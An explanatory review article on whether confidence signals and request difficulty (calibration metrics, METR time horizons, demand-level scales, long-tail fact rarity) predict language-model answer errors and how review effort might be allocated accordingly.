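# Do model uncertainty and request difficulty predict answer errors, and should checking scale with them?

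## What it means for a signal to predict errors

A language model may be right nearly every time on one kind of question and only half the time on another, and its wrong answers often read just like its right ones. Error prediction is the attempt to tell wrong answers from right ones before anyone knows the correct answer, using anything observable about the request, the model or the answer. Its main practical use is deciding which answers to check before relying on them.

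That decision is most clearly needed in software, where models now write code faster than people can read it. *AI agents are great at writing new code* (Hale, 2026) describes review as the next bottleneck. *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* (Cawley, 2026) reports a study which found that verification "has not kept pace with that shift". *AI编程工具催生“代码大爆炸”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu, describes an unnamed financial-technology firm whose monthly output of code rose from 25,000 to 250,000 lines, leaving more than a million lines unreviewed. At the article's estimate of about 40 minutes per thousand lines, reviewing that backlog would take about 670 hours. The account is second-hand and the firm may not be typical, but any team in that position will check some of its code closely and some of it barely, whether or not it has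 a rule for choosing.

The proposal that checking should scale with uncertainty makes a factual claim, that a usable error signal exists, and a practical one, that checking effort should go where the signal is high. An error signal is any number, available before the correct answer is known, that should be higher when an answer is more likely to be wrong. The practical claim also depends on how much harm an error does, how much effort a check takes and how often the check finds the error. Even a perfect signal is of little use if reviewers cannot recognise the mistake when they look at it. If checking takes so little effort that every answer can be checked, a poor signal does little harm. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026) complain in *ECUASn* that papers usually score the answers with one metric and the uncertainties with another, and that neither metric measures how good the user's final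 decision to accept or reject an answer will be.

### Calibration and discrimination

Most methods report their signal as a confidence, a number from 0 to 1 meant to be the probability that the answer is right. The error signal is then one minus the confidence. Confidence can be informative in two senses that are easy to confuse.

Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that 80% of the answers given 0.8 confidence are right, 30% of those given 0.3 are right, and so on. Calibration is a property of a whole set of answers, not of any single answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that reports 0.7 confidence for every answer and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to identify which answers are wrong.

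Discrimination is how well a model's confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the scores' actual values. A model that gave 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one would discriminate perfectly but be far too confident in its wrong answers.

Calibration and discrimination are also largely independent in real models. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong et al., 2025) tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark, using three kinds of signal: token probabilities, a confidence figure written by the model, and hedging words such as "probably". Across models, the correlation between calibration and discrimination was generally low, and for hedging words it was close to zero. Good calibration is therefore very weak evidence that a model's confidence will separate good answers from bad ones.

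### Three measures and a worked example

Three measures are standard. For each of *N* answers, let *p* be the confidence and let *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, puts answers of similar confidence into groups ("bins") and averages the gap between each group's accuracy and its mean confidence, weighting by the number of answers *n* in the group:

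$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

The Brier score is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome. Lower is better, and it responds to calibration and discrimination together:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one right and one wrong answer at random, bet that the right one has the higher confidence, and AUROC is how often the bet wins. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ties count as half a win, a convention that *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) spells out and that matters whenever a model uses only a few confidence values:

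$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(p^{+} > p^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p^{+} = p^{-})$$

where *p*⁺ is the confidence of a random right answer and *p*⁻ that of a random wrong one.

Suppose a model gives ten answers. It assigns a confidence of 0.9 to five of them, and four of those are right. It assigns 0.6 to the other five, and two of those are right. The model is overconfident in both groups, by 0.1 in the first (0.9 against an accuracy of 0.8) and by 0.2 in the second (0.6 against 0.4). Each group has half the answers, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15.

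The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. In the first group, the four right answers at 0.9 add 0.01 each and the wrong one adds 0.81, for a total of 0.85. In the second group, the two right answers add 0.16 each and the three wrong ones add 0.36 each, for a total of 1.40. The sum over all ten answers is 2.25, so the Brier score is 0.225.

AUROC compares each right answer with each wrong one, so six right answers and four wrong ones give 24 pairs. In 12 pairs, the right answer scores 0.9 and the wrong one 0.6, and each pair counts as one. Ten pairs are tied, four at 0.9 and six at 0.6, and each counts as half. In the last two, the wrong answer scores higher, and these count as zero. The total is 17 out of 24, so the AUROC is about 0.71.

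The signal benefits users when the system can withhold some answers. Coverage is the share of requests the system answers, and the selective error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. Answering all ten requests gives full coverage and a 40% error rate. Answering only the five at 0.9 cuts the error rate to 20%, at 50% coverage. A reviewer who checks the five answers at 0.6 covers three of the four errors, while five answers picked at random would contain two on average. The fourth error is among the answers at 0.9. It is a confident error, meaning a wrong answer with a low predicted risk, and checking only the 0.6 group will miss it.

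### Why a low calibration error can mislead

The table shows how far the measures can diverge when the ten answers stay the same and only their confidence values change. Each distinct confidence value forms its own group for ECE.

| Confidence attached to the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for the first five, 0.6 for the rest | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
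| 0.8 for the first five, 0.4 for the rest | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 for every right answer, 0.98 for every wrong one | 0.40 | 0.384 | 1.00 |

The second row is a model that always reports its average accuracy. Its ECE is perfect, but it gives every answer the same score, so using it to choose five answers to check is no better than choosing at random. The original signal in the first row would help a reviewer choose, yet its ECE is worse. The original signal does have the better Brier score, but only by a small margin.

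The Brier score can do this because it splits into parts, a result Murphy published for weather forecasts in 1973. When every answer in a group shares the same confidence, the score equals the calibration error (the squared gaps), minus the resolution, plus a constant that depends only on overall accuracy. Resolution is how far the groups' accuracies lie from the overall accuracy. In the original example the sum is 0.025 − 0.040 + 0.240 = 0.225. A forecast that always equals the overall accuracy has zero calibration error and zero resolution. ECE measures only calibration.

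In real models, the signal with the lower ECE can be worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared signals from small open-weight Qwen2.5 models on 842 questions, of which the models got about 28% right. Stated confidence, which the model writes out when asked, had an ECE of 0.037, against 0.070 for agreement among ten sampled answers. But agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171; always giving 28% confidence would have scored about 0.202). Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed close to the average. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, it never rose above 0.50 once calibrated. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. For a third signal, a classifier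 that reads the model's internal activations, ECE fell from 0.050 to 0.034 when the number of bins went from 15 to 10.

A model that is usually right can also have a low ECE when its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. If it reports 0.97 for everything and is right 95% of the time, its ECE is 0.02, but the 5% of answers that are wrong have the same score as the rest. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*, found that instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, tends to push nearly all probability onto a single answer, which creates these conditions. In two plots of their results, the signal with no meaningful relation to correctness has the lower ECE. Its AUROC is only slightly lower than the other signal's, so a second summary number is not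 a complete safeguard, and they recommend looking at the plots.

Researchers disagree about whether ranking or calibration matters more. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC rather than calibration measures because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and agreement among a few samples is coarse, though either may still rank answers well. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider ranking less useful in deployment, and Estienne and colleagues say a metric has a major flaw if it ignores inflated or deflated uncertainties as long as the order is preserved. Much of the disagreement depends on how the signal will be used. A team that can check fifty answers a day needs only the ranking, since it can start with the least confident answers and work upwards, whereas a rule such as "check whenever the chance of error exceeds 5%" needs calibrated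 probabilities.

Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination, however. The third row of the table is the original signal with 0.9 relabelled as 0.8 and 0.6 as 0.4. Anyone with enough answers of known correctness to learn the true rates can do this. The relabelling makes calibration perfect but leaves AUROC unchanged. No relabelling that keeps the order will raise AUROC, so poor discrimination is the more serious fault for choosing what to check.

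Developers rarely publish either kind of figure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found no calibration results in any of them, although the earlier GPT-4 report had included some. They describe the review as illustrative and say they may have missed isolated cases.

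### Missing knowledge and ambiguous questions

A model may have low confidence because it has not learned a fact, such as how many lines a sonnet has, or because the question has more than one reading. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, give the example "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", to which "anagram" and "dyslexia" are both fair answers. Researchers call uncertainty from missing knowledge epistemic, and more training or a reference source could reduce it. They use the term aleatoric for uncertainty that comes from the question or the data, which no further knowledge would remove.

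The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the terms suggest. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, point out that the uncertainty caused by an ambiguous question stops being irreducible once the model can ask the user what they meant. They also show that the standard definitions contradict one another. For example, a learner may have narrowed a coin down to two possibilities, always heads or always tails. Its epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, but close to its minimum if it means how many hypotheses remain. For error prediction, naming the concrete cause of the uncertainty is safer than relying on these labels.

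*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) uses 539 matched sets of questions. Each set has a version with one right answer, a version with several ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and a version missing so much context that nobody could answer it without asking for clarification. On average across five models, all 16 signals tested ranked errors best on the single-answer questions, where missing knowledge was the only source of doubt. The AUROC of GPT-4.1's stated confidence fell steeply, from 0.92 on those questions to 0.63 on questions with several valid answers and 0.66 on a mixture of single-answer and ambiguous ones. A smaller test on the newer GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 found the same general decline.

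When a question has four equally good answers, a model that has learned them all may give each a probability of 0.25, and its samples will differ. Signals based on probability or agreement then indicate uncertainty about a correct answer. When a question was ambiguous, the models in this experiment hardly ever asked for clarification. They repeatedly answered according to one interpretation, so the signals indicated confidence when they should have indicated uncertainty.

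Staliūnaitė and colleagues seem to find the opposite, that ambiguity makes signals raise false alarms. Asked how many levels Pac-Man has, a model can fairly answer 256 (all of them) or 21 (those before the difficulty stops rising). Yet an error predictor based on the spread of meanings among sampled answers estimated a 73.8% chance of error. The conflict comes partly from grading. Staliūnaitė and colleagues accept an answer that fits any valid reading, while *Why Don't You Know?* marks every committed answer to an ambiguous question as wrong, even if it matches what the user meant. Whether a signal raised a false alarm or missed an error therefore depends partly on what counts as an error, and anyone measuring a signal has to decide that beforehand.

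Adding a separate estimate of ambiguity helps. It lowered the predicted chance of error on the Pac-Man question to 0.0% and left the sonnet question at 1.2%. But the estimate is weak. The ambiguity score was 0.53 for the Pac-Man question and 0.44 for the sonnet question. The estimate's AUROC for detecting ambiguous questions was about 0.7 on a data set built around such questions and 0.62 on ordinary trivia.

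The right response to uncertainty depends on its cause. Looking something up can supply a missing fact, but it cannot establish what the user meant. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend retrieval or further training for missing knowledge and abstention for ambiguity. For ambiguity, *Why Don't You Know?* would instead have the system ask the user, which seems better when a user is there to reply. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) tests for the cause by clarifying the question and measuring the uncertainty again. In experiments with GPT-3.5-turbo and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, uncertainty fell most on questions classed as ambiguous and least on those classed as gaps in knowledge. It still fell somewhat on the knowledge gaps because a clarification also carries information, so the two causes differ only in how much the uncertainty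 drops.

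## Difficulty of the request as a predictor of errors

A team can estimate how difficult a request is as soon as it arrives, whereas most error signals are available only once the model has begun its answer. The team can use the estimate to choose a model or set aside time for checking. But difficulty has no natural unit, so someone has to score each request, and the scores help only if the high-scoring requests are the ones this particular model gets wrong.

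Item response theory, the branch of statistics that psychologists use to analyse tests, supplies the usual link between difficulty and success. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, set out its common two-parameter form:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the request's difficulty on the same scale, and *a* sets how sharply success falls as difficulty passes ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. In an ordinary exam, statisticians estimate *b* from the answers of many test-takers. A new request has no earlier answers, so *b* has to come from something else observable: the time a skilled person would need, the formal size of the problem, the abilities it calls for, or how hard people find it.

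### The time a skilled person needs

METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long a human professional takes to complete it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR timed the 228 tasks, mostly in software, that it used until May 2026. Engineers typically made about four attempts at each task, and METR took the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and used an expert's estimate. AI agents then attempted each task several times, and a program scored the results.

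METR fits a falling curve to each model's results:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\,\log_2 t$$

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *α* reflects the model's overall ability, and *β* is the drop in the log-odds of success each time the task doubles in length. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. It measures how difficult a task the model can manage, and has nothing to do with how long the model itself works.

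Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, in METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and is now doubling about every 3.6 months.

A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length, and its horizon is much shorter if the user needs a higher success rate. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, released in August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, which differ by a factor of about 5.5. If the same ratio held for a model with a 27-hour horizon, its 80% horizon would be about five hours.

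Two points are enough to recover GPT-5's whole curve, with *β* at about 0.56:

| Time a skilled person needs | GPT-5's chance of success on the curve |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 99% |
| 4 minutes | 95% |
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The top rows are extrapolations. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The curve's general shape still matters for deciding what to check, because the failure rate rises gradually with task length and no length marks a switch from safe to unsafe. On this curve, a reviewer who skipped every task under ten minutes would skip some that the model fails about one time in ten.

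The time a task takes a human is a good guide to its difficulty for AI across the full range of tasks, from seconds to many hours, but a much weaker one over the range where many everyday requests fall. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data for 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relation between log time and difficulty. They found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, and rises steadily outside that range. The smooth decline in the middle of the table therefore comes partly from the formula, and knowing that a task takes 20 minutes rather than 3 barely helps predict whether the model will fail.

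Tasks of similar length also differ greatly in how often a model succeeds at them. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A predictor based on length would give all of them roughly a 50% chance of success. That would be well calibrated on average, but a reviewer couldn't use it to distinguish the tasks GPT-5 always completed from those it always failed.

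METR's time horizons are imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR's suite had few very long tasks at that time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation of that analysis. METR's trend can therefore be sound even though its absolute horizons are too uncertain to support a rule such as "review everything over four hours".

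A team outside software would also need its own curve. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. In its follow-up work, agents did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when a program scored it, and horizons differed greatly between fields. The November update added tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Two requests that would take a person equally long can therefore carry very different risks of error. Outside a test suite, nobody has timed the request, so the user can only guess *t*.

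### The formal size of the problem

Some problems have a size that a program can count exactly. In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave models a grammar, which is a list of rules for building strings of symbols, and asked whether the rules could produce a given string. They generated 200 random grammars with up to 500 rules for combining symbols, and strings of up to 50 symbols. Since the grammars were new, no model could have memorised the answers. The theory of computation implies that the number of reasoning steps must grow at least in proportion to the size of the grammar, and faster than in proportion to the length of the string.

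Guessing gives 50% on this test. OpenAI's o3 did best of the eight models, averaging 70.4%, while o4-mini averaged 59.2% and GPT-4.1 averaged 53.9%. Accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of combining rules, and near 500 rules every model was at or below chance. Accuracy also fell as strings got longer, most steeply between 5 and 15 symbols, depending on the model. The models date from spring 2025, and newer ones may well stay accurate on larger grammars.

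Grammars of the same size still varied a good deal in difficulty, especially for the stronger models, and mostly the same ones were hard for most of the models. Size is therefore only part of what makes an item difficult, and the rest is partly shared across models.

The experiment also suggests that the amount of reasoning a model produces is an unreliable measure of difficulty. The amount should have grown steeply with string length, but it peaked at around 10% of the models' token limits and then shrank. Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the strategies used by the GPT-4.1 models, whose reasoning is open to inspection. As the strings got longer, these models moved from working through the rules to guessing from superficial features. A model may therefore produce a short chain of reasoning either because the problem is easy or because it is hard and the model has stopped applying the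 rules. Because the answer is yes or no, many of the guesses are right, so a reviewer who sees only the answers will find it hard to notice that the model has started guessing.

Formal size is the least ambiguous measure of difficulty and the easiest to obtain, but few requests have one. For a contract to be summarised, the word count is a poor guide to whether a clause on page 40 changes the meaning of one on page 3.

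### Annotated demand levels

A more general method is to compare what a request demands with what the model can do. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, begin with a limitation of average scores. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, but that average doesn't show how much more likely the model is to solve the easiest problem than the hardest.

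Their method uses 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the request is (atypicality) and how much of it there is (volume). Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above, with a written rubric and sample questions for each level. A language model applies the rubrics. For example, a classic puzzle asks where Sally will look for a marble she left in a basket after Anne moves it to a box. That might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Zhou and colleagues annotated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks this way and called the result ADeLe, for annotated demand levels.

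Volume has its own scale because a request can be hard even when each of its steps is easy. Ten simple additions, marked correct only if all ten are correct, require no more mathematical skill than one. But a model that gets each addition right 98% of the time, independently, will get all ten right only 82% of the time.

To predict errors, the developer runs a model on the annotated questions and finds the level on each scale at which its success rate drops. These levels form the model's ability profile. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a request demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because the request demands more than its ability on the second scale. For better predictions, Zhou and colleagues train a small statistical model, which they call an assessor. It uses the demand levels and a score for how easily someone could guess the answer to estimate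 the chance that a given language model will succeed.

Across 15 language models, the assessors predicted success on individual questions better than both predictors that read a numerical encoding of the question's text and language models fine-tuned for the purpose. The advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks missing from the training data. A predictor trained on raw text can learn which topics a model often gets wrong, but this may not help when the topics change, whereas "needs four levels of logical reasoning" means the same in a new field. Keeping its meaning across fields is the most important property a difficulty measure can have for checking, because users' requests rarely resemble the questions used to tune the checking rule.

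The method has not yet been shown to work outside benchmarks, where requests are vaguer and have no answer key. It also needs new results for each new language model, because abilities change from model to model while the demands of a question stay the same.

Models can also fail because of tendencies that ability and demand don't cover, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured several, including risk aversion and the habit of answering beyond one's knowledge. More ability never hurts in the formula above, but a tendency can be too strong or too weak. A model that avoids risk will turn down a good gamble, and a reckless one will accept a bad one, even if the arithmetic is trivial for both. The researchers therefore gave each question a range of suitable values for the tendency instead of a single difficulty. Using abilities and tendencies together gave better predictions than using either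 alone. The questions written to measure tendencies were deliberately easy, so errors on them show that a model can fail for reasons that no difficulty scale would measure.

### Easy for people, hard for models

The oldest way to measure a question's difficulty is to ask people how hard it looks or record how many of them get it right. Users make a similar judgment when they skip checking an answer because the question seems too simple to get wrong.

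In the *Nature* paper *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM model families make more errors on questions that people expect to be harder. They did, but they also made errors on the easiest questions, so there was no level of difficulty at which users could safely stop checking.

Those models are now long out of date, and newer ones make far fewer errors on easy requests. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions about elementary skills such as counting objects, following a simple rule or reading a sign. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try.

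Models scored lower on consistency. The questions come in 136 families of four, each an original and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers. The top five models averaged 85.8%, and results ranged from 18.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Small differences on a single attempt grow over sixteen. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on one attempt and by 29.4 points on sixteen.

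These error rates don't show how common errors are on ordinary easy requests, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from known failures. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they filtered the variants in a similar way. Everyday questions that look equally simple should produce fewer errors. But 16 of the 18 models came out after the question-writing had ended, so nobody picked the questions to trip up those models, and the exam is still good evidence that errors on simple requests persist.

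About 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes of visual perception, mainly misjudging a position or direction in an image and miscounting objects. A language model assigned these causes, and a second one put the share at 72%. The top nine models were consistent 83% to 97% of the time on families that use only text, compared with 64% to 89% on families with images. For these models, an image that has to be read closely is a more useful warning of error than a question that looks hard.

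The types of question that were harder for people tended to be easier for the models. People were least accurate on mathematical and verbal reasoning (76% and 77%) and most accurate on vision (84%), while the models' accuracy ranged from 98% on mathematical questions to 83% on vision. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. The team's selection of questions probably exaggerates this pattern, because it left out questions that were easy for both people and models. Even so, people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, and counting objects was among the easiest tasks for people but among those where the models were least accurate.

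In the final set, the models were no more accurate on questions that all four human testers solved (89%) than on questions that three of the four solved (93%). This is weak evidence, because one tester's slip can move a question from one group to the other, but it suggests that unanimous human success is not a reason to skip checking a model's answer.

Some questions are nevertheless hard for models, and different models often struggle with the same ones. In one family of four questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three questions had the same logic but produced 11 failures in total. Other models' results on that exact question would have been a strong predictor of error, but a person who read all four would have had little reason to single it out.

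Asking the strongest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the same question again would seldom have revealed its errors either. Judging by its scores, it failed all four attempts on about 2.1% of the questions and gave a mix of right and wrong answers on only about 0.4%.

Word puzzles show a milder version of the same mismatch. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, used 58 of the *New York Times*'s Spelling Bee puzzles, in which players make words from seven letters and must include one particular letter. Each puzzle came with the success rates of 10,000 human solvers, some of whom may have used the site's hints. Models were more likely to miss words that more people missed, but the correlation was only 0.28 to 0.42.

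Some of the exceptions are extreme. People found "data" 91% of the time, but the models missed it 94% of the time, and they missed "papa", "ammo" and "illicit" even more often. Most of the 39 model set-ups were small open-weight Qwen3 models, which lower the average but don't explain all the misses. "Data" was a valid answer in five puzzles, so the models had 195 chances to find it and did so about 12 times. Even if Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, the stronger models, accounted for all 12, their nine set-ups still missed the word in at least 33 of 45 chances. Tuck and Verma suspect that models favour typical-looking letter sequences, but they did not test this. These errors are also omissions from a list, which a reader may find harder to spot than a wrong word.

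### Errors among the easy requests

Difficulty can predict errors well, but checking only the hard requests can still miss many errors, because easy requests usually far outnumber hard ones. Suppose a team receives 1,000 requests, of which 900 look easy and 100 look hard, and the model gets 2% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones wrong. Checking only the hard requests would miss 18 of the 48 errors.

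| | Requests | Error rate | Errors | Checks needed per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look hard | 100 | 30% | 30 | 3.3 |
| Look easy | 900 | 2% | 18 | 50 |

Checking only the hard requests takes 100 checks and covers 30 of the 48 errors, roughly six times as many as the five or so expected in a random 100. Difficulty predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.78. The other 18 errors, more than a third of the total, reach users unchecked, in answers they have the least reason to doubt.

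The proportion depends heavily on the mix of requests. If only 20 of the 1,000 looked hard and the error rates stayed the same, the hard group would contain 6 of about 26 errors. The rule would be just as sensible for each request, but it would leave more than three-quarters of the errors in place. To tell which situation it is in, a team needs to know how many requests fall into each group as well as the two error rates.

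Lowering the bar for "hard" is inefficient because it adds about 50 checks for each extra error covered. A better approach is to divide the easy group using a second signal. Suppose that 90 of the 900 easy-looking requests involve reading an image, and that the model gets 11% of those wrong but only 1% of the other 810. The easy group still contains 18 errors, but about 10 of them are in the 90 image requests. Checking those 90 along with the hard requests takes 190 checks and covers about 40 of the 48 errors.

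## Rare, reworded and misleading requests

It also makes sense to separate unusual requests from easy-looking ones, since models learn from examples and should do worse where examples are few. A request can be unusual because it asks about a rarely mentioned fact, rewords a familiar task, or includes irrelevant material that looks relevant. Each raises the error rate for a different reason, and only the rarity of a fact is easy to estimate before the model answers.

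### Facts that are rare in the training data

A language model learns facts by predicting text, so it trains far more on a fact that thousands of documents repeat than on one that appears twice. Researchers call rarely mentioned facts the long tail. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how strongly accuracy depends on this repetition. For a question about Dante's birthplace, for example, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence, the correct answer.

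BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of trivia questions right when around 10 documents mentioned both names, and more than 55% when around 10,000 did. To test whether the documents caused the difference, researchers trained a smaller model twice, once with the relevant documents for a sample of questions and once without them. Accuracy dropped sharply on the questions that had lost many documents. People who could read the background text did best on the rarest questions, which suggests that those questions were not simply harder to understand.

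A checker can't use this count directly to predict errors because it requires the correct answer. A checker who doesn't know Dante's birthplace can only count documents about Dante. Kandpal and colleagues found that this simpler count tracked accuracy overall, but not for the rarest facts, where the two names appeared together fewer than five times. The two-name counts ranked questions in nearly the same order across five large text collections, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. Someone without access to a commercial model's training data could therefore get a fair estimate of the two-name count from a public collection.

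Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024), in *LMD3*, avoided the need for an answer by measuring how much training text resembles the question. A separate model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, and gives similar texts nearby vectors. The density at a question's vector *x* is its average similarity to the *n* training texts:

$$\mathrm{density}(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K_h(x_i,x)$$

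The function *K* shrinks as the training text *x*ᵢ gets farther from the question, and *h* sets how quickly. Adding paraphrases of 1,000 test questions to a model's fine-tuning data raised the density around those questions, and the density predicted the gain in accuracy.

Density worked much less well on ordinary training data. Kirchenbauer and colleagues compared density with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to the model, for a model trained on about 3.5 billion text segments. Texts with many close neighbours had slightly lower perplexity, as expected, but an estimate from randomly chosen training texts showed the opposite relationship. Density can be used to detect near-copies of a question, but there is little evidence that it would help a checker identify which everyday answers are wrong.

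Most later work uses popularity instead, such as how many views a subject's Wikipedia page gets. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, cite Kandpal's paper and Mallen and colleagues' 2023 paper as evidence that models' factual knowledge closely follows popularity. They asked GPT-5 and two small models to write about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. A program split each response into claims and looked for support in the subject's Wikipedia page. In a second version, the program could also use Wikipedia search results.

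| GPT-5's supported claims | Popular, own page | Rare, own page | Popular, with search | Rare, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 74% | 50% | 66% | 53% |
| Natural disasters | 88% | 63% | 76% | 62% |
| Car models | 77% | 63% | 67% | 59% |

GPT-5 did worse on rare subjects in every row, but the gap roughly halved when the program had more evidence. Rare subjects have pages with less information, so some of the unsupported claims may well be true. River lengths allow a cleaner comparison because each has a reference value. GPT-5's average error was 17% for rare rivers, 4% for moderately popular ones and 10% for the most popular. The two small models were off by 63% and 80% on rare rivers.

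The result also depends on the measure of popularity. English and Chinese page views correlated at 0.62 for rivers but only 0.16 for natural disasters, so a disaster that looks obscure in one language may be well known in the other.

Rarity can also make a model say less rather than make more mistakes. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 600 subjects, measuring each subject's popularity by its number of statements in Wikidata. Recall, the share of the reference facts that the model produced, fell from 0.387 for popular subjects to 0.242 for rare ones. Precision, the share of its statements that were right, fell only slightly, from 0.792 to 0.757. In Braslavski's test, by contrast, GPT-5 made nearly as many claims about rare rivers as about famous ones. Rarity is less useful for finding false statements if the model leaves out what it can't recall.

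Newer models have usually stored rare facts but often can't retrieve them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it in the original article. They counted it as recalled if the model could answer each of four standalone questions about it correctly in more than half of the gradable attempts.

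Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. The difference in recall was much larger, and it narrowed when the model could reason before answering:

| Gemini 3 Pro's failures to recall a stored fact | Popular facts | Rare facts |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 15% | 37% |
| With reasoning | 4% | 17% |

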